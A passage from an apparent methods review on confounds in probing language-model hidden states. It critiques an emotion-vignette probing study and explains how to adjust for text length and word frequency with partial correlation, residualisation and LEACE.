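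The probes separated vignettes from neutral texts almost perfectly by the third to sixth layer. They were 1% to 7% worse at telling the eight emotions apart on the vignettes than on the keyword-rich texts, and the drop was smaller in the larger models. Keeman concludes that models have two separate mechanisms, one that detects that a text is emotional without relying on keywords and another that identifies the emotion and partly depends on them.

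The vignettes contained more vivid detail than the neutral texts, so the probe might have detected vividness rather than emotion. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 detailed stories without emotional content, about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. The probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct classified none of these stories as emotional. It gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes.

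Keeman also ran a zero-shot baseline on that model. Without the two examples, the AUROC for vignettes against neutral texts stayed at 1.000, and the AUROC for the eight emotions rose from 0.934 to 0.938.

### What the zero-shot baseline adds

The two examples were the same for every text, so they could not have leaked the label, and the baseline tested only for priming. The eight-emotion score had room to rise, unlike the score of 1.000, but it changed by only 0.004. Noise could easily explain that difference, since the score's 95% interval with the examples ran from about 0.90 to 0.96. This is reasonable evidence that the probe on this model does not need the examples, but Keeman did not repeat the test on the other five models.

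Keeman goes further and says that the examples contribute "no signal" to the encoding. The study's own attention analysis makes this doubtful. Apart from the start token and punctuation, the final colon attended most to the words "joy" and "sadness" from the examples and "emotions" from the question. The examples probably affect the hidden state, even if the probe doesn't need them.

The study does not specify whether the question was also removed. If the prompt still asked for an emotion, the baseline can't show that the model represents emotion when it processes a story without being asked for one. Probing the last token of the story, with no question or examples in the prompt, would test this.

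### Were the neutral texts the same length?

Keeman does not report the lengths of the 96 neutral texts or any token counts. The vignettes averaged 115.8 words and the 24 detailed stories 104.5. An appendix describes the ordinary neutral texts as comparatively flat and procedural, which might mean they were shorter.

The 24 stories are indirect evidence that length is not the main explanation. Suppose the probe used only length, with a cut-off halfway between the averages for vignettes and neutral texts. Stories of 104.5 words would be classed as neutral only if the neutral texts averaged more than 93 words, because (115.8 + 93.2)/2 = 104.5. The two classes would then differ by less than 23 words. If lengths were normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.999 would require a standard deviation of about five words or less, which is implausibly small for stories of this length. Length may have helped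 the probe, but it alone is unlikely to explain a near-perfect score.

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) later expanded the collection to 192 vignettes and 192 neutral texts, including the original ones. Each neutral text keeps the characters, setting and approximate word count of its vignette. In one vignette, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund, while in the neutral version the fund has grown by four percent. The two texts have 82 and 81 words. The dataset lists a word count for every text, so a length-only baseline would be easy to run.

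### Could word counts separate the texts?

Keeman checked the original vignettes against fixed lists of about 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, plus about 35 positive and 35 negative words. Most vignettes contained no listed emotion word and at most one positive or negative word. Keeman reports no word-count classifier trained on the vignettes and neutral texts, like the TF-IDF baseline that came within 9 points of Bollepally and colleagues' emotion probe.

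A fixed word list is a much weaker test than a trained classifier because it covers only the words someone chose in advance. A classifier could learn that "urn" or "withdrawal" appears in emotional stories and "routine" in neutral ones.

Keeman scored the texts in the larger dataset with VADER, a standard word list for positive and negative sentiment, and found a significant difference between vignettes and neutral texts (p = 1.76 × 10⁻¹⁰). The published test statistic is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.69 for VADER, which was not trained on these texts. Keeman attributes the difference to words that describe the situation, such as "died" and "wrong", and reports that none of the strongly positive or negative words VADER found names an emotion.

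This supports the claim that the vignettes avoid emotion words, but a probe can use "died" as easily as "devastated". A classifier trained on word counts would probably separate the texts better than VADER does, and measuring how much the probes outperform word counts requires training one.

Keeman suggests that the probe at layer 0, the token embeddings, is effectively a word-count classifier. The 24 detailed stories had an average score of 0.32 at that layer, which fell to 0.04 at layer 10. But a colon has the same embedding after every text, so a probe that read only that embedding would give every text the same score. If the scores varied, either "layer 0" includes some attention or the probe read other tokens. Zhang and Zhong's probes on the last token's embedding scored 14.3% and 14.4%, close to the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven classes.

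The probes reached their ceiling in early layers, which Keeman interprets as a sign of fast, general detection of emotion. But vocabulary is also easy to recover from early layers, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

### Stakes, topics and style

The 24 detailed stories rule out vividness alone as the explanation, but they also lack human relationships, danger and consequences. A probe that detects people in trouble would therefore give these stories a low score, just as a probe for emotion would. A better test would add vivid stories in which people face a serious problem but the situation calls for little emotion. Some researchers may consider high stakes part of what makes a text emotional, and for them the distinction matters less.

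The eight-way results have a different weakness. Keeman used ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which splits the texts without regard to topic. Three other vignettes share each test vignette's emotion and topic, and on average about 2.4 of them are in the training set. If the training set has other grief stories about bereavement, the probe can classify a grief story correctly by recognising bereavement. Training on two topics and testing on the third would make it harder for the probe to rely on topic.

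Keeman did use the topics to test separately whether vignettes about the same emotion have similar hidden states even when their topics differ. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction. With only four vignettes for each emotion and topic, the tests had an estimated 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed, so the lack of significant results is not evidence that the models encode only topic.

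It's unclear whether keywords caused the drop of 1% to 7%, because the two sets of texts also differ in other ways. Crowdworkers wrote the keyword-rich texts about their own experiences, while Keeman wrote the vignettes in the third person. Adding an emotion word to each vignette and rerunning the probes would isolate the effect of keywords.

The transfer test partly addresses these concerns about style. Probes trained on the keyword-rich texts identified the emotions in the vignettes with an AUROC of 0.809 to 0.943, even though the two collections have different authors and styles. This is better evidence that the models represent individual emotions than a high score within either collection would be. The probes could still rely on situational words that appear in both collections, since people who describe losses in either style may mention death.

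Probes trained on vignettes and tested on keyword-rich texts scored higher, from 0.924 to 0.961. Keeman takes this to mean that vignettes yield a purer signal of emotion, but the keyword-rich texts are also easier to classify. When each score is compared with that of a probe trained on the same kind of text as the test set, the loss from transfer differs by less than 0.01 between the two directions for three of the six models.

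### Copying hidden states between texts

Keeman also tested whether the models use this information by copying hidden states from keyword-rich texts into runs on the vignettes. When the two texts expressed different emotions, the intervention succeeded in all 17 pairs. Keeman concludes that the copied states carry a general signal that a text is emotional, which helps the model identify the vignette's own emotion.

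The study counts copying as successful if the model's answer shifts towards the emotion of the source text. For example, copying states from a text about rage into a vignette about grief succeeds if the answer moves towards "rage". Under this definition, the result would suggest that the copied states carry a specific emotion, contrary to Keeman's interpretation.

### Small samples and one author

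The scores come from held-out texts, and chance would not produce a nearly perfect ranking of 96 vignettes against 96 neutral texts. The main drawback of the small sample is that it limits how varied the texts are. Because the scores are so close to perfect, they also can't show whether some models detect emotion better than others.

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote all the vignettes and had no independent panel check them. The paper acknowledges this limitation and treats the near-perfect detection as evidence that the models represent the vignettes as emotional. That argument is circular, because a probe that had learned how Keeman writes emotional and neutral scenes would score just as well. Testing the existing probes on pairs by other writers, with raters who confirm the emotion, would distinguish between the two explanations.

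## Adjusting for length and word frequency by statistics

Researchers can't always rewrite their texts, which may be real user conversations or a fixed benchmark, and matching by length may leave only a handful. Statistical adjustment keeps every text and estimates how well the probe would do if length or word frequency did not vary. The estimate depends on assumptions about how length relates to the hidden states and the concept. If an assumption is wrong, the adjustment can leave the confound in place or remove part of the concept along with the confound.

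### Partial correlation

Partial correlation suits concepts measured on a scale, such as how much grief a text expresses. Let x be the probe's score, y the rated grief and z the length. The researcher regresses x and y on z, then correlates the two sets of residuals, which are the parts that length does not predict. Three ordinary correlations give the same result:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

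Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.74 with rated grief and 0.90 with length, and grief has a correlation of 0.80 with length. Then

r_xy·z = (0.74 − 0.72) / √(0.19 × 0.36) = 0.02/0.26 = 0.08.

With 200 texts, the standard error is about 0.07, so this is indistinguishable from zero.

The adjustment can fail if the researcher measures length in the wrong unit. Suppose the score and grief are related only through token count, which has correlations of 0.90 and 0.80 with them, as before, so that their raw correlation is 0.72. Controlling for token count reduces this correlation to zero. Controlling for word count, which correlates at 0.95 with token count, reduces it only to 0.21, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the probe detects more than length.

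### Counting claims in a sentence

*Verifiable but Not Predictable* applied this method to a concept closely tied to length, the number of propositions in a sentence. Three annotators had divided each of 6,093 Wikipedia sentences into propositions. The paper trained linear probes on embeddings of 5,062 sentences and tested them on 539, using correlations between ranks:

| Predictor | Correlation with reference count | With token count controlled | Equal-length pairs ordered correctly |
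|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on MiniLM | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding 4B | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |
| Token count | 0.810 | −0.042 | undefined |
| CPIDR, a rule-based counter | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Count of verbs and event nouns | 0.570 | −0.064 | 48.3% |

Only the probes keep a positive correlation after controlling for token count. The MiniLM probe's correlation of 0.490 means it accounts for about 24% of the variation in ranks that token count does not explain. The −0.042 for token count itself has no useful meaning, because controlling for a variable removes all of its variation.

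The 2,341 equal-length pairs come from only 539 sentences, so each sentence appears in nearly nine pairs on average. The paper's intervals for this measure assume the pairs are independent, so they are too narrow. The intervals for the partial correlations come from resampling whole sentences, and even the lowest of them starts at 0.317.

### Length and frequency as covariates

For yes-or-no labels, the researcher can put the probe's score into a logistic regression together with the confounds:

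log-odds of grief = β₀ + β₁s + β₂L + β₃F,

where s is the probe's score, L the token count and F the average log frequency of the words. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much the score helps to distinguish texts of the same length and word frequency. Each score must come from a probe that did not train on that text. Conditional probing makes a similar comparison with the full hidden states.

A linear term for length misses differences in spread between groups. In the earlier example, both groups averaged 100 tokens, with standard deviations of 10 and 30. The log-odds that a text of length L belongs to the first group are then ln 3 − (L − 100)²/225. A regression on L alone gives length a coefficient of zero, so it needs an L² term as well to control for length completely.

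Adjustment also makes the estimate of β₁ less precise. In a linear regression, a correlation of 0.9 between the score and length multiplies the variance of this estimate by 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.3. The researcher would need about five times as many texts to estimate the score's contribution as precisely as if length and score were unrelated.

### Scoring only pairs of equal length

AUROC compares pairs of texts, so the researcher can restrict it to pairs of equal length. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, split AUROC by group in this way for image embeddings. Applied to length, the measure is

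AUROC_within = Σ_g v_g·AUROC_g,

where g is a length group and v_g is that group's share of all the equal-length pairs.

In the earlier example, 20% of the 200 short texts and 80% of the 200 long texts are about grief. Of the grief–neutral pairs, 32% have equal length and 64% consist of a long grief text and a short neutral one. Ranking texts by length alone orders that 64% correctly and ties on the 32%, for an overall AUROC of 0.80. Among equal-length pairs, the AUROC is 0.5.

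This requires no model of how length affects the score, but it has the same limits as matching texts within length bins.

### Residualisation step by step

Residualisation adjusts the hidden states instead of the score, then gives a new probe the chance to use what is left:

1. Split the texts into a training set and a test set.
2. On the training texts only, regress each dimension of the hidden states on length. This gives h ≈ a + bL, where b is the direction in which the hidden states shift as texts get longer.
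3. Subtract that shift from every text, h′ = h − b(L − L̄), where L̄ is the average length of the training texts.
4. Train a new probe on the adjusted training texts.
5. Test it on the adjusted test texts.
6. Try to predict length from the adjusted test texts, with a non-linear model as well as a linear one.

To control for word frequency too, the researcher regresses the hidden states on L and F together.

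*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applied residualisation to a probe that predicts from the prompt whether the model's code will pass its tests. Averaged over 50 splits, the AUROC was 0.881 with the original hidden states and 0.842 with prompt length removed. A classifier using only prompt length scored 0.657. The paper chose the layer within each training set.

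Prompt length therefore predicts success to some extent, but the probe does almost as well without it. The 0.842 may even be too low. If harder problems take longer to describe, removing prompt length also removes some information about difficulty, which the probe can legitimately use to predict wrong code.

### Removing a direction from a probe of source quality

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) removed a direction for length instead of subtracting a fitted shift. They studied how language models weigh conflicting sources in a workplace chat about venture capital, marketing or public health. One source described either a suitable statistical method or an unsuitable one full of jargon. They trained a difference-of-means probe on the last prompt token to distinguish the two in one subject, then tested it on another.

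The messages with unsuitable methods were shorter. In OLMo 3.1 32B, length alone had an AUROC of 0.49 for venture capital, 0.85 for marketing and 0.94 for public health, or 0.81 pooled. Pradhan and Goley regressed length on the hidden states, removed the resulting direction and recomputed the probe. They also removed a direction for jargon density, the share of words that appear on a list of 39 technical terms:

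| Trained on and tested on | Original AUROC | Length removed | Jargon density removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital, marketing | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Venture capital, public health | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Marketing, venture capital | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Marketing, public health | 0.96 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Public health, venture capital | 0.83 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Public health, marketing | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
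| Mean | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

They conclude that the hidden states carry substantial information beyond prompt length. The best evidence is the score of 0.91 for venture capital, where length alone was useless.

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 does not measure how much length had helped. Probes trained on venture capital were unlikely to rely on length, since the two kinds of prompt differed there by 5 tokens on average. Yet removing length reduced their performance about as much as it did for the probes that transferred between marketing and public health. The removed direction may have contained part of the signal for methodology.

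Jargon density, by contrast, was higher for unsuitable methods in venture capital and marketing but lower in public health, so a classifier using density alone often transferred in the wrong direction, with a mean AUROC of 0.33. Removing density lowered OLMo's mean slightly and raised that of another model, Qwen 32B, from 0.83 to 0.93. These means average over large increases and decreases, and all these scores are based on one suitable and one unsuitable method description per subject.

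### What a removed direction leaves behind

The direction that best predicts length is not always the one to remove. Suppose one dimension of the hidden states is L + n and another is n, where L is length, n is independent noise, and both have a variance of 1. Length equals the first dimension minus the second, so a regression of length on the hidden states finds the weights v = (1, −1). Removing the part along v leaves (L + 2n)/2 in both dimensions. This still has a correlation of 0.45 with length, so a new linear probe can partly predict length from it.

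*LEACE* (2023) proves what complete linear removal requires. Let k be the vector of covariances between each dimension and length, here (1, 0). An affine transformation, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift, removes all linear information about length if and only if its linear part sends k to zero. Among all such transformations, the LEACE method makes the smallest average squared change to the hidden states. With one confound, its formula reduces to

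h′ = h − k·[v·(h − h̄)]/(v·k),

where h̄ is the average hidden state.

| Method | What remains | Correlation with length | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the part along v | (L + 2n)/2 in both dimensions | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Remove the part along k | 0 and n | 0 | 2 |
| LEACE | n and n | 0 | 1 |

In this example, the subtraction in step 3 of residualisation gives the same result as LEACE. Subtraction uses each text's length, whereas LEACE, once fitted, needs only the hidden states.

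If the confound is a category, such as a length bin, LEACE gives every category the same average hidden state. No linear classifier can then predict the category better than a constant guess, under any convex loss. If length is treated as a continuous number, the guarantee covers only linear regression with squared error. Both guarantees hold for the data used to fit LEACE. He, Li and colleagues show that the error remaining on new data grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of texts, so a few hundred texts are too few for a model with thousands of dimensions.

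Non-linear traces of length can survive linear removal, and even a linear probe may be able to use them. Suppose one dimension encodes (L − L̄)², and lengths are distributed symmetrically around L̄. This dimension has no covariance with L, so linear removal doesn't change it, but it separates two groups whose lengths have the same average and different spreads. Regressing on length bins instead of L would remove this trace. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character count along a curve, which suggests that such traces are realistic. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the hidden states, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

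### Removal that relies on a probe

Before LEACE, a common method was iterative null-space projection. It trains a linear probe for the confound, removes the probe's weight direction, and repeats. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can destroy the information a researcher wants to keep. In one test, the task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the researchers had lengthened the sentences that contained them, which made length the confound.

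The experiment started with a classifier that ignored length, so removing length should have had no effect. Instead, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and it fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one run, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

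The length probe had also put weight on features of number words, so each projection mixed or removed some of them. Kumar and colleagues kept the classifier fixed in these tests. Retraining the classifier could compensate for mixed features, but not for removed ones.

LEACE avoids this problem by using covariances instead of a trained probe, and it removes far fewer dimensions. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of null-space projection removed 360 and still left some linear information about the tags.

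### Losing part of the concept

Even an exact eraser can remove part of the concept if the concept is correlated with length. Suppose the hidden states are cY + sL plus noise, where Y is 1 for grief. Regressing them on length alone gives a slope that includes some of c, because longer texts are more often about grief. After subtraction, the gap between the class averages is

c(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between label and length. For two equally large classes with a standardised length difference of d, r² = d²/(d² + 4). The gap shrinks by 20% when d is 1 and by half when d is 2.

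He, Li and colleagues prove a related limit for any eraser that gives long and short texts the same average. If the label is associated with length and the class averages still differ after erasure, length remains linearly detectable within at least one class. For example, suppose 80% of long texts and 20% of short texts are about grief, and grief raises a probe's score by 1. Grief alone then makes long texts score 0.6 higher on average, so to equalise the averages, the eraser has to make long texts score 0.6 lower than short texts of the same class.

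After the adjustment, the score gap between long grief texts and short neutral ones falls from 1 to 0.4, and pairs of this kind make up 64% of the total. If a score difference of 1 equals two standard deviations and scores are normally distributed, the AUROC drops from 0.92 to 0.79, even for a probe that never used length. Pradhan and Goley's mean fell by the same amount. The match is a coincidence, but the example shows that such a fall is not evidence that a probe relies on length.

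*LEACE* reports that retraining a classifier brought back much of the gender bias that erasure had reduced. The classifier predicted people's professions from BERT embeddings of their biographies, with gender as the confound. Before erasure, the share of people classified correctly within a profession typically differed between men and women by 0.198. Erasure reduced this gap to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings.

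Within-class adjustment avoids this conflict. The researcher includes the label in the regression on the training texts, h ≈ a + cY + bL, and subtracts only the length term. If the effects are additive, the full gap c remains. Task-conditional LEACE, a version by He, Li and colleagues, removes the confound's covariance within each class. They tested it on chest X-rays, where a chest tube was strongly associated with a collapsed lung. LEACE had made linear classifiers less accurate at diagnosing the condition, and the task-conditional version recovered most of the lost accuracy. Their experiments used images, but the proofs apply to any vectors with two yes-or-no labels.

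### Fitting on the test texts

An adjustment fitted on all the data can pass information about the test labels to the probe. Suppose three texts have the labels 4, 5 and 9. Before splitting them into training and test sets, the researcher subtracts the overall averages from the hidden states and the labels. The labels become −2, −1 and 3, and the hidden states now add up to zero, so the third is minus the sum of the first two. A linear probe with no intercept that fits the first two texts exactly will therefore predict −(−2 − 1) = 3 for the third, which is correct whatever the texts contain.

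*Verifiable but Not Predictable* describes a retracted pilot with a similar flaw. The pilot used 48 sentences and fitted whitening on the test sentences. Whitening rescales the embeddings to equal variance in every direction. It seemed to raise the partial correlation of a modern encoder from 0.44 to 0.58, while the older MiniLM reached only 0.14. When whitening was fitted on thousands of training sentences and no test sentences, it lowered the larger Qwen model's value from 0.455 to 0.348, and MiniLM scored higher than both Qwen models.

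### Adjusting for a consequence of the concept

As with the earlier example of detail, a sentence's length depends partly on how many claims it makes, so controlling for length understates how well a probe predicts the number of claims. If the probe responds only to length, the partial correlation is zero whether more claims make a sentence longer or the association between claims and length comes only from how someone collected the sentences. We therefore can't tell from the correlations whether to adjust.

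Adjusting for length can even create a correlation. Suppose length depends on both grief and the writer's wordiness, which are unrelated, and the probe detects only wordiness, so its score has zero correlation with grief. If grief and the score each have a correlation of 0.6 with length, the partial correlation between them, controlling for length, is −0.36/0.64 = −0.56. Among texts of equal length, those with more grief tend to come from less wordy writers, so the probe appears to detect the absence of grief.
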